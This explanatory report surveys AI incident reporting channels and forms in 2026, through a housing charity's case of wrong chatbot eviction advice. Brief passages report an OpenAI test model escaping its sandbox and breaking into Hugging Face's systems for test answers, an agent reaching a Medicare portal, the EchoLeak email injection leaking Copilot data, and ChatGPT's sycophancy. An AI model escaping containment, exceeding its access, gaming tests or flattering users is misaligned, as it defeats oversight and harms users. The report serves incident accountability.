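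The interviews took place in 2022, and companies have changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2022, practitioners said that involving users was important, but there was little sign that they did it. Since 2023, more studies have described companies that bring users into testing, auditing and red teaming. Some of these companies also include incidents that users report to customer service in their formal audits.

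Most of this involvement still happens through user researchers and similar staff, who speak to users on the developers' behalf, usually once the main features are final. According to the review, unequal power, poor means of communication and weak incentives to continue also hinder work with outsiders.

The same review suggests that practitioners, as well as non-specialists, have trouble with tools. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the free toolkits for measuring fairness or explaining a model's decisions. Now many use them and adapt them to their own products, but some misuse them. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to claim that a model was fair. Wider use of a tool is therefore weak evidence of better auditing, and the method behind a company's favourable result deserves as much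 scrutiny as the method behind a charity's unfavourable one.

The review's evidence is limited because most of its studies relied on interviews, in which people describe their own work, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80 per cent included participants from the United States, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may also work at companies that take it more seriously than most.

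More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. The employee who reads the housing charity's findings may fully agree with them but have no power to change the chatbot. She would probably find a dated error rate with the questions attached more useful than a general complaint, because she has to persuade a manager who has never met the tenants.

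## Usage barriers in incident reporting channels

When a client of the housing charity has already given up her home because of a chatbot's answer, the charity needs somewhere to report the incident. By late 2026 it had several channels available. Most of them accept only certain people or certain complaints, and a case like hers can go unnoticed and never reach any of them.

### Six filters on the way to a database

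*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an incident has to pass.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the client's case could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can see it | She moves out and never learns that she had a right to stay |
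| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | The caseworker notes that she was misinformed, but does not ask by whom |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | She closed the chat window and kept no copy |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | Her screenshot stays in a confidential file |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper prints the story in a language that no contributor reads |
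| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The charity sends an error rate, with no event attached |

Because the losses compound, six filters that each let through half of the incidents reaching them would leave only about 16 of 1,000 in the database. The rates in this paragraph are invented, but they help to show why an easier form may change very little. Suppose instead that each filter lets through 90 per cent, except attribution, which lets through only 5 per cent. The database then receives about 30 of the 1,000. If every remaining witness reported, it would receive 33. If people instead recognised half of the AI failures, rather than one in twenty, it would receive 295.

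Multiplying the chances of passing each filter also magnifies differences between kinds of incident. An incident with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six filters reaches the database about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), while one with a 30 per cent chance reaches it less than once in a thousand times. A threefold difference at each filter therefore becomes a 729-fold difference across all six.

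According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with vocal English-speaking victims, such as a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media. Cases of bias that go to court have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote people are the least likely to be recorded. For example, a credit-scoring model may penalise certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country until somebody replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern. Wrong eviction advice falls in between, because losing a home is serious but happens to one household at a time and rarely makes the news.

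The same paper gives a rough idea of how much a database can miss. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and half of those 12 were safety tests or general accounts, not individual cases.

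That estimate could be much too high, because it applies ChatGPT's failure rate in conversations that OpenAI called "challenging" to every chatbot and every conversation on the subject. Most of the conversations also probably led to nothing that anyone would report as an incident. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still contain only a tiny fraction of the cases.

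Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated share of bad responses fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. Both could happen because conversations about self-harm roughly tripled and the press paid more attention. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms this private, since reporting channels are unlikely to capture them well.

### Recognising an AI incident from outside

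Attribution can be difficult even for an organisation with security staff. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for test answers. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but had not identified whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents probably were, according to its technical report on the incident.

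A second case from 2026 is harder to interpret. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and word reached the government in September. The dates alone do not show what the agency running the portal had noticed in the meantime. It may have detected nothing, or it may have seen unusual activity and wrongly attributed it to a human intruder or a software fault. It may also have realised that an AI agent was responsible without being able to tell whose.

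The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the agency saw nothing, better monitoring would help. If it saw something and misread it, agents that identify themselves would help. A public reporting channel would have been useful before September only if the agency already suspected an AI. In all three cases, the developer could have shortened the delay by telling the agency as soon as it knew.

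Developers cannot detect every incident themselves. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Companies have logs and alarms for service faults like these, but no alarm sounds when a chatbot gives a tenant fluent but mistaken legal advice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that finding harms with diffuse effects may depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

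### Seven choices in designing a channel

Incident reporting channels differ in their design as well as in who can use them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that a designer has to make, based on a study of incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. The last column applies these choices to the AIID.

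| Choice | Options | The AIID's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable for harm | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments | Anyone sends them and the database's editors receive them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
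| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action | Publication |

In the fourth row, a "situation" is a hazard that people are exposed to. For example, the chatbot's wrong answer about locks becomes a situation once tenants can use the chatbot.

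A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system for learning usually protects reporters from penalties, as the aviation system does, while a system for accountability needs names and evidence. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both goals and suggest building separate ones. The housing charity wants the website to correct the chatbot and to be held accountable for the client's lost home, so it may have to send the same facts to two places in different forms.

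Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because each may know something the others do not. Their best evidence comes from collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that US aviation's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of these. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that other sources had also submitted.

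A designer can widen coverage by building a separate system for each group or by giving one system several forms. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different aviation workers, while MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, is a single system with several forms. Separate systems work well for pilots, who learn from their employers and training which one to use. A caseworker does not know whether her complaint concerns a developer, a deployer, a consumer right or a breach of the AI Act, so a single entry point leading to different forms would probably suit her better. AI reporting has instead developed towards separate systems.

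### The channels open in late 2026

The table compares seven existing channels and one proposal.

| Channel | Who may report | About what | Identity | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own forms and addresses | Users or security researchers, depending on the form | Harmful behaviour, misuse or security faults | Varies | Follows its own policy |
| AIID | Anyone | Harm or near harm involving an AI system | Named or anonymous | Reviews and publishes cases, with no power to order a correction |
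| National authorities in the EU | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Set nationally | Takes the complaint into account |
| EU complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches by AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | Name and contact details required | Tells the complainant if the case is outside its remit |
| EU downstream channel | Companies building on another company's general-purpose model | Suspected breaches by the model's provider | Name and contact details required | Examines the information |
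| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to providers | Harmful practices and breaches of the Act | Anonymous if they wish | Can reply through a secure inbox |
| New York Attorney General's portal | Workers who know of misconduct at AI companies | Dangerous or potentially illegal activity | Confidential | Decides whether to investigate |
| Proposed consumer hotline | Consumers | Good, bad and neutral experiences of AI | Undecided | Would inform state attorneys general |

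None of these channels requires anyone to correct the chatbot after a report. A regulator may eventually order a correction, but only if it finds that somebody has broken a rule.

The most direct way to report an incident is through the developer's own channel. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six explicitly described a reporting channel: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Eight described rewards for finding faults. These counts cover only what the frameworks say, so a developer counted as having no channel may still have one. Magic, for instance, is counted as having none, although it has a web form for reporting security weaknesses.

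Existing reporting channels do not always suit ordinary users. Microsoft's portal accepts anonymous reports but is meant for security researchers. Anthropic gives users an email address for safety problems, which requires less of them. A tenant who uses a chatbot on a property website may find neither channel, because she has no reason to know which company's model it uses.

The AIID is the most open of the channels. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 934 were anonymous and the rest came from only 123 named contributors. Contributors send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts as well as news articles, so the charity could publish its own account, without anything that identifies the client, and submit that. However, it would first have to write up the incident as a journalist would, and the database can only record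 what happened.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a similar collection, listed 9,218 incidents at about the same time, compared with the AIID's 1,460. The monitor takes its material from a news service and uses language models to sort it. One event can become several entries if articles about it are published more than four days apart, so the monitor has not necessarily found six times as many incidents. For the charity, the main difference is that incidents enter the monitor through press coverage.

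### Checking the EU's three tools

The European Union's AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Press accounts that month described three tools for reporting suspected breaches to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Commission's pages confirm the main points.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from individuals and organisations in any official EU language, but they have to identify themselves. It excludes complaints about breaches of national law, other EU laws, and Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which set the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Complaints about those articles go through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open only to downstream providers, and they have to explain why they qualify. The Commission's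 *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool dates from November 2025, as Pingen recorded in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), although a lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* calls all three channels new. The office can forward a complaint to a national authority if warranted, but only with the complainant's prior consent. Help Net Security reports the forwarding but leaves out the consent requirement, which matters to people worried about who will see their names.

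The Commission is inconsistent about who counts as an insider. Its whistleblower page refers to people connected to providers, while its complaints page also includes people connected to deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their work. Pingen's examples of insiders are employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A nurse whose hospital uses an AI system to rank referrals works for a deployer, so she appears eligible to use the anonymous tool under the complaints page but not under the whistleblower page.

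Despite its broad name, the public complaints tool covers only systems that the AI Office alone supervises. PPC Land describes two groups of these systems. The first, with some exceptions, consists of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The second consists of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* describes the same division, with national authorities supervising most other systems.

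Articles 53 to 55 require providers of frontier models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But a charity or independent researcher who believes that a developer skipped an evaluation cannot report it through any of the three channels. The public tool is open to everyone but does not cover these obligations, the second channel is only for downstream providers, and the third is only for insiders.

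A downstream provider, such as a property website, can complain to the Commission about its supplier but may have good reason not to. PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps personal data from such complaints for ten years after closing the file, and that the supplier can get access to the file to defend itself. The website would be accusing its supplier, by name, in a document the supplier can read.

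### New York's portal and the idea of a hotline

New York's channel is also for insiders. On 17 September 2026, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to tell her office (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the portal for these complaints as secure and confidential, which does not necessarily mean anonymous. In November, James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

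A caseworker who has seen only a chatbot's answers has no inside knowledge, but her evidence may still interest an attorney general. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says that many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, generally under broad consumer protection laws. Filing an ordinary consumer complaint could therefore be more useful than searching for an AI-specific reporting channel.

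In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes an online portal where consumers would tell state attorneys general about their experiences with AI products. It would ask for good and neutral experiences as well as complaints, so that the reports would be less one-sided. Frazier accepts that respondents may not represent the public, but considers some information better than none.

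The hotline would make disclosure and capture easier, since an incident would not need to appear in the news first. It would help less with attribution. Frazier wants it to be separate from existing complaint services, partly so that staff can collect precise information about AI. But only people who already know that an AI was involved would call a separate AI hotline, so the hospital patient whose appointment came three months late would not think to use it.

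An ordinary complaints office could ask people whether AI played a part, with "I don't know" as a possible answer, and ask the hospital or company the same question. The reports would be less detailed than those from Frazier's hotline, and the staff would need some training. But the office would also capture complaints that people would send anyway, such as the patient's letter about waiting times.

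### What the housing charity could report, and where

If the charity is in an EU country, it should report first to the property website, which can change the chatbot's instructions before anyone decides whether it broke the law. The charity can also ask the website which developer's model it uses and send that developer the same flaw report, though neither the website nor the developer has to agree with it.

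The client who lost her home and the client who had packed but phoned before leaving are both suitable cases for the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts near misses. An error rate of nine dangerous answers in a hundred is not suitable, because it describes a hazard rather than an event. The charity could include the rate in its published account of a client's case, where it would show that her experience was not a freak result.

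The charity probably cannot use the EU complaints tool. The property website built its chatbot on another company's model, so the chatbot and the model have different providers, and the website is unlikely to count as a very large platform. If the client had asked ChatGPT directly, OpenAI would have been the provider of both the system and the model, and the tool could have been the right place for a complaint about a breach of the Act.

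The charity would take a complaint about the website's chatbot to its national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products meet EU rules. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that any person or organisation with reason to believe someone has infringed the Act may complain to this authority. The authority then takes the complaint into account in its work, but this does not guarantee an investigation.

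Whichever authority is responsible, the charity has to name a breach of the AI Act, and giving wrong advice about eviction is not obviously one. It would have a better case if the website had concealed from tenants that they were talking to a machine, because the Act has transparency rules. The advice may well breach consumer law, but that complaint would go to a consumer regulator. The charity's lawyer could probably work this out in an afternoon, but a tenant acting alone would be more likely to give up.

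### Why companies' duties to report are not enough

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but these laws are too narrow to cover problems like the charity's, so the public still needs to report them.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
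| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours |

The EU also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* is the source for New York's shorter limit, and Sidhu and colleagues are the source for most of the definitions. A critical safety incident can be the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It can also be a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside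 a test designed to provoke it. A client's loss of her tenancy after bad advice from the chatbot fits none of these definitions. The chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU Act, so the website would probably have no duty to report her case there either.

Even a case that fits the definition reaches the authorities only if the company learns of it and agrees that it qualifies. If the harm leaves no trace in the company's logs, the company depends on outsiders to report it. A legal duty to notify the authorities could make some companies less willing to hear from outsiders, because a convincing report from a user may start the notification deadline. This is only a possibility, but it resembles the way fear of culpability makes some firms avoid looking for hazards.

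People affected by an incident may also learn nothing from the company's report. Mengesha and colleagues found that California and New York do not require public disclosure, and that no rule requires the EU's reports to be compiled or published. Mandatory company reporting therefore informs an authority, but an affected tenant, for example, still gets no receipt and cannot find out whether anyone has described her case correctly.

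California's SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, though its narrow definition of such incidents applies to them too. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI goes further by requiring companies to create channels through which users can report problems, according to Wei and Heim. It also requires companies to report illegal content to the government, which could well discourage some users from complaining.

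Differing definitions also make all of these channels harder to use. The AIID counts near misses, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so the case of the client who had only packed her bags meets the first definition but not the second. Sidhu and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with how to count a recurring failure. If 11 clients receive the same wrong answer, one database could record a single incident and another could record 11. The charity needs to know which applies to decide whether to send one report or 11.

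They also found little work on how to support voluntary reports from the public, including how people with limited technical knowledge could manage them. They propose building a report in stages. The first stage would ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system, how she was using it, the kind of harm and a suspected cause. She would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The recipient would assign the report a number so that she or someone with more technical knowledge could add to it later. A caseworker could complete the first stage from her notes, without knowing whose model the website uses.

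## Report forms and what happens to a report

Anyone who finds a reporting channel still has to fill in its form, and the forms differ greatly. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues then designed FLARE-AI, which lets a reporter write one report and choose who receives it.

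### FLARE-AI field by field

The form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. Reporters begin with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does the case involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the ordinary process ends and they get directions to specialist authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. If the answer is "no", the first two answers determine the type of report. If harm has occurred, it is a security incident report when an attacker could use the flaw and an incident report otherwise. If no harm has occurred, it is a vulnerability report when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard report otherwise.

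The six core fields are the AI system, the kind of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional, so the identifier apparently does not have to be a name.

Later fields depend on earlier answers. Only reporters who think an attacker could use the flaw see the field about what access the attacker would need. Choosing "psychological" harm opens a list of narrower harms, such as harassment. Choosing an AI system brings up links to its developer's policies, so the reporter can name one that the system may have broken. The reporter can also add steps for reproducing the flaw, her country, evidence files, and a session identifier (a code that helps the developer find the conversation in its records).

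At the end she can download the report without leaving a copy on the site, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems she named. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a demonstration that, for now, delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take them. Longpre and colleagues did not design it to file reports with regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

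### Who tested the form

The project grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. It acts on the call for standard flaw reports that Longpre and Appel described in 2025. Between June and August of that year, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers and red-teamers also used early versions to report real flaws they had found. They had trouble with some of the terms, wanted the option to answer "unknown", and asked for space to explain each file they uploaded. The designers made these changes.

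The organisations consulted did not include an advice charity, a hospital or a trade union, so the tests show that experts could use and improve the form, but not that a caseworker could. There are no published figures yet on how many reports people have sent through FLARE-AI or how many led to a correction. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research.

### Conflicts between reporters and recipients

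Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted detail. Longpre and colleagues describe this conflict and five others, and acknowledge most of the drawbacks of their solutions.

| Conflict | What the designers chose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or detailed | Six compulsory fields, with others shown only when relevant | A minimal report may lack what the recipient needs, so somebody has to write back |
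| Structured or free text | Lists of categories, with space to add details | Categories reflect their authors' view of risk, and staff have to read the free text |
| Everyday user or security expert | Plain labels, definitions on demand and "unknown" as an answer | Too many unknowns make a report hard to act on |
| Privacy or usefulness | Optional contact details, with an explanation of why they help | Nobody can question an anonymous reporter |
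| One form for all developers or one for each | A common form that adapts to the system named | Small developers may struggle to connect their own software to it |
| All kinds of flaw or specialist handling | One entry point, with separate directions for child abuse material | The reporter has to recognise the special case at the start |

Some small wording changes matter a great deal to lay reporters. The designers changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original label seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. A tenant worried about retaliation might have abandoned the report at that point.

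A more doubtful change was to have reporters choose the kinds of impact before describing the flaw, rather than after, as in the first version. The designers wanted the categories to guide the description. This probably makes reports easier to sort, but like a ready-made list of harms in an auditing tool, it may lead reporters to leave out a harm that fits no category.

### The housing charity fills it in

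The charity wants to report the chatbot's answer about locks and the client who lost her home because of it.

| Field | What the charity could write | Where a lay reporter might get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already caused | Yes | The charity also has an error rate, which is not an event |
| Use by a bad actor | No | A dishonest landlord could send tenants to the chatbot, and "yes" opens several technical fields |
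| Contact | The charity's own address | She may think she has to name the client |
| AI system | The property website's chatbot, model unknown | She does not know whose model it uses |
| Kind of flaw | False legal information | The categories draw on a list made for software security |
| Description | The question, the answer and what the client did next | She may leave out the exact wording |
| Impact | Economic and psychological | Losing a home could fit several categories |
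| Severity | Very serious for the client | The form has a separate rating for harm to society, which she has no way to measure |
| Cause | Unknown | Only the companies can tell whether the training data or the website's instructions were at fault |
| Country | The country where the client lives | She may skip it, although the same answer could be correct elsewhere |

She could complete all six compulsory fields from her notes, but sending the report would be harder. The software picks the relevant developer from the model that the reporter names, and she cannot name the model. The property website is also unlikely to be among the recipients. FLARE-AI would help her write a better report, but she would have to download the report and email it to the website herself.

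### Many small reports

One tenant who gets a wrong answer from the chatbot cannot show that it often gives wrong answers, but reports from a hundred tenants might. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) develop this idea, which they first proposed in 2025. An organisation invites everyone affected by a particular AI system to report bad experiences, combines the reports over time, and acts when they reveal a pattern. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity.

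Dai and colleagues distinguish this from an incident database, which collects events involving many systems, and from a flaw report, which a developer can deal with by itself. They know of no public scheme for an AI system that meets their full definition. They base the idea on the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, in which analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the combined reports showed that the increased risk was mainly among younger men.

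Another American system shows that collecting reports is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks and other lenders to the companies, which must respond. Academics who analysed the complaints in aggregate found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted.

The closest AI example involved no reporting form. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and users posted examples of it approving of conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. Likes and reposts roughly aggregated these examples, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts about people who developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, which drew no comparable response. They suggest that separate personal stories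 were weaker evidence of a pattern, though they accept that the problem was probably also harder to fix.

A hospital came closer to the full idea by collecting doctors' comments on an AI system that writes notes during appointments. Researchers grouped the comments to find recurring errors that could affect patients' safety. Like the pilots who report to NASA, these doctors had the training to recognise an error.

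### When some groups report less

Suppose the housing chatbot's advice harms 1,000 tenants who read it in their first language and 1,000 who read it in their second. If 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second report the harm, the website receives 100 reports from the first group and 20 from the second. Its staff might conclude that the advice harms five times as many first-language readers as second-language readers, when it harms the same number of each.

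Dividing each count by its reporting rate would correct the counts, since 100 ÷ 0.10 and 20 ÷ 0.02 both give 1,000. But the rates are unknown because the website has no count of the harmed tenants who stayed silent. Dai and colleagues describe three ways to handle this, each requiring an assumption.

An analyst who compares the two groups by their raw report counts has to assume that harmed people in both are equally likely to report, which is false here.

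She can instead assume a limit on how far the reporting rates differ. If neither group is more than twice as likely to report as the other, the true ratio of harm lies between 2.5 and 10, so the first group must be worse off. If the rates could differ fivefold, the ratio lies between 1 and 25, and the groups may be equally harmed. Dai and colleagues used limits like this in an earlier method for detecting discrimination, for example in bank lending. The conclusion depends on the limit, and she cannot tell from the reports whether the limit is right.

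The charity's remaining option is to look for evidence outside the reports, for example by asking 100 harmed tenants from each group whether they had reported the problem. If two in the second group had, the best estimate of its reporting rate would be 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The 20 reports could therefore represent between about 280 and more than 8,000 harmed tenants. The charity would also have to find harmed tenants without relying on their reports, and assume that people who avoid forms still answer surveys. Checking whether the 20 reports are genuine would not help it estimate the reporting rate, because the check would not cover the people who did not report.

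Checking for patterns every week also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of one, 20 independent checks have a 64 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The earlier method uses a sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the analyst checks. The test does not correct for incidents that go unreported, so the analyst still needs the assumption about reporting rates.

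### Lessons from medicine and transport

Governments already run systems that combine individual reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and two other Stanford researchers, draws on 21 studies of such systems in the United States to propose one for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could report the rest.

The division between compulsory and voluntary reporting comes from medicine. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug sold without safety testing, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that drugs were safe before selling them. A 1962 law added a duty to report harmful reactions after sale. Today manufacturers must report serious problems, while patients and doctors may do so voluntarily. Voluntary systems alone miss many events, but compulsory reporting with a broad definition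 can overwhelm an agency with minor cases. Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. California did this with its data breach law, which legislators extended to biometric data.

The US road safety regulator required developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within a day. These fast reports helped it find software faults and recall vehicles quickly. In aviation, people who report honestly are protected, and Gailmard and colleagues want similar protection for AI companies, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct.

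They also advise using existing systems where possible. A nurse whose hospital's AI-enabled device fails would report it through MedWatch, which covers medical devices, and MedWatch staff would flag that AI was involved. This suits non-specialists because a nurse may already know MedWatch and doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the fault.

The proposal would do less for the housing charity, whose case would fall into the voluntary part. Gailmard and colleagues accept that starting with a narrow set of events could draw resources away from existing harms such as bias. They also point out that reports are hard to interpret without usage figures. A chatbot with 100 reports and a million users has one report for every 10,000 users, while one with 20 reports and 10,000 users has one for every 500. Only the companies know how many people use each chatbot, so a regulator would need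 the power to demand those figures.

### Sorting and checking

Whoever first receives the charity's report has to decide which team should handle it and how urgently. OpenAI's reward scheme for safety flaws, for example, has two teams that sort submissions, according to ITPro's *Open AI targets AI misuse crackdown with new bug bounty program*. To qualify, the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. That rule saves staff from investigating faults they cannot reproduce, but it would also exclude a wrong answer about locks that appears in 12 per cent of conversations, regardless of how many tenants read it.

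Duplicate reports also need careful handling. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. Later copies are a nuisance when one report fully explains a flaw, but aggregated reporting relies on them as evidence. The website should group the reports from 11 clients so that its staff read about the problem once, but it should keep the number of reports and the date and wording of each. Otherwise a common fault could look like a single complaint.

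Next, somebody has to check the report by trying to reproduce the answer. With a 12 per cent failure rate, a reviewer would have to ask the question 24 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. If she tried only twice, she would usually miss it and dismiss a real fault. The charity can help by giving the exact question and its own count, such as six wrong answers in 50 attempts.

### Investigating the cause

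Reproducing a fault does not explain it, and faults in AI agents are especially hard to explain. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to draft a letter ending her tenancy, and the agent also sends it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause. The developer may have trained the agent to finish tasks without checking (a system factor). Her email account may have allowed the agent to send messages without her approval (a contextual factor). Or the agent may have misread "draft" as "send" (a cognitive error). More than one may apply, and each calls for a different remedy.

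The tenant has only the letter, but to choose between these explanations an investigator needs the agent's activity log, including her instructions and any reasoning it wrote down, as well as documents about the system and the permissions of its tools. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues describe three obstacles to getting and using this evidence.

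Developers may delete the relevant data before anyone reports an incident. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If the agent sent the letter on 1 March and the tenant reached the charity on 10 April, the 30-day period would already have ended. A quick, incomplete report could therefore be more useful to the tenant than a thorough one a month later. Longer storage would help investigators but expose more private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for risky uses such as financial decisions.

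Developers can investigate their own systems but have little incentive to publish what they find. In 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public information describes the attack, but outsiders could not tell why the defences failed or whether the fix was adequate. Privacy law and trade secrets limit what Microsoft can release, so Ezell and colleagues want official investigators to have secure access to material that the public cannot see.

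A regulator may not have staff who can interpret the information it can access. In medicine, a partnership of university researchers found some serious drug reactions sooner than the FDA did. A similar arrangement could help with AI, but the universities would also need secure access.

The charity may still hear nothing after it submits a report. FLARE-AI's design lets recipients send updates to the reporter, but it cannot force developers to do so. In the American complaints system for banks, companies reply because they have to. If AI developers had a similar duty, the charity would learn what happened to its own report, but somebody would still have to read the reports together to find patterns.

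### Easier forms and worthless reports

Making it easier to report could bring in more reports than anyone can read, many of them useless. According to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, specialists raised this concern about FLARE-AI and thought the tool would need the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate cases. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a recent example of the problem, to which GitHub responded by dividing its reward scheme into a public and a private one. Dai and colleagues add the risk of organised campaigns, like those that flood a product with bad reviews.

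GitHub pays for reports and FLARE-AI does not, so the comparison is imperfect. Without a reward, fewer people have a reason to send invented flaws. But a language model can now write a plausible report in seconds, and someone with a grudge against a developer has a reason to send one even without payment.

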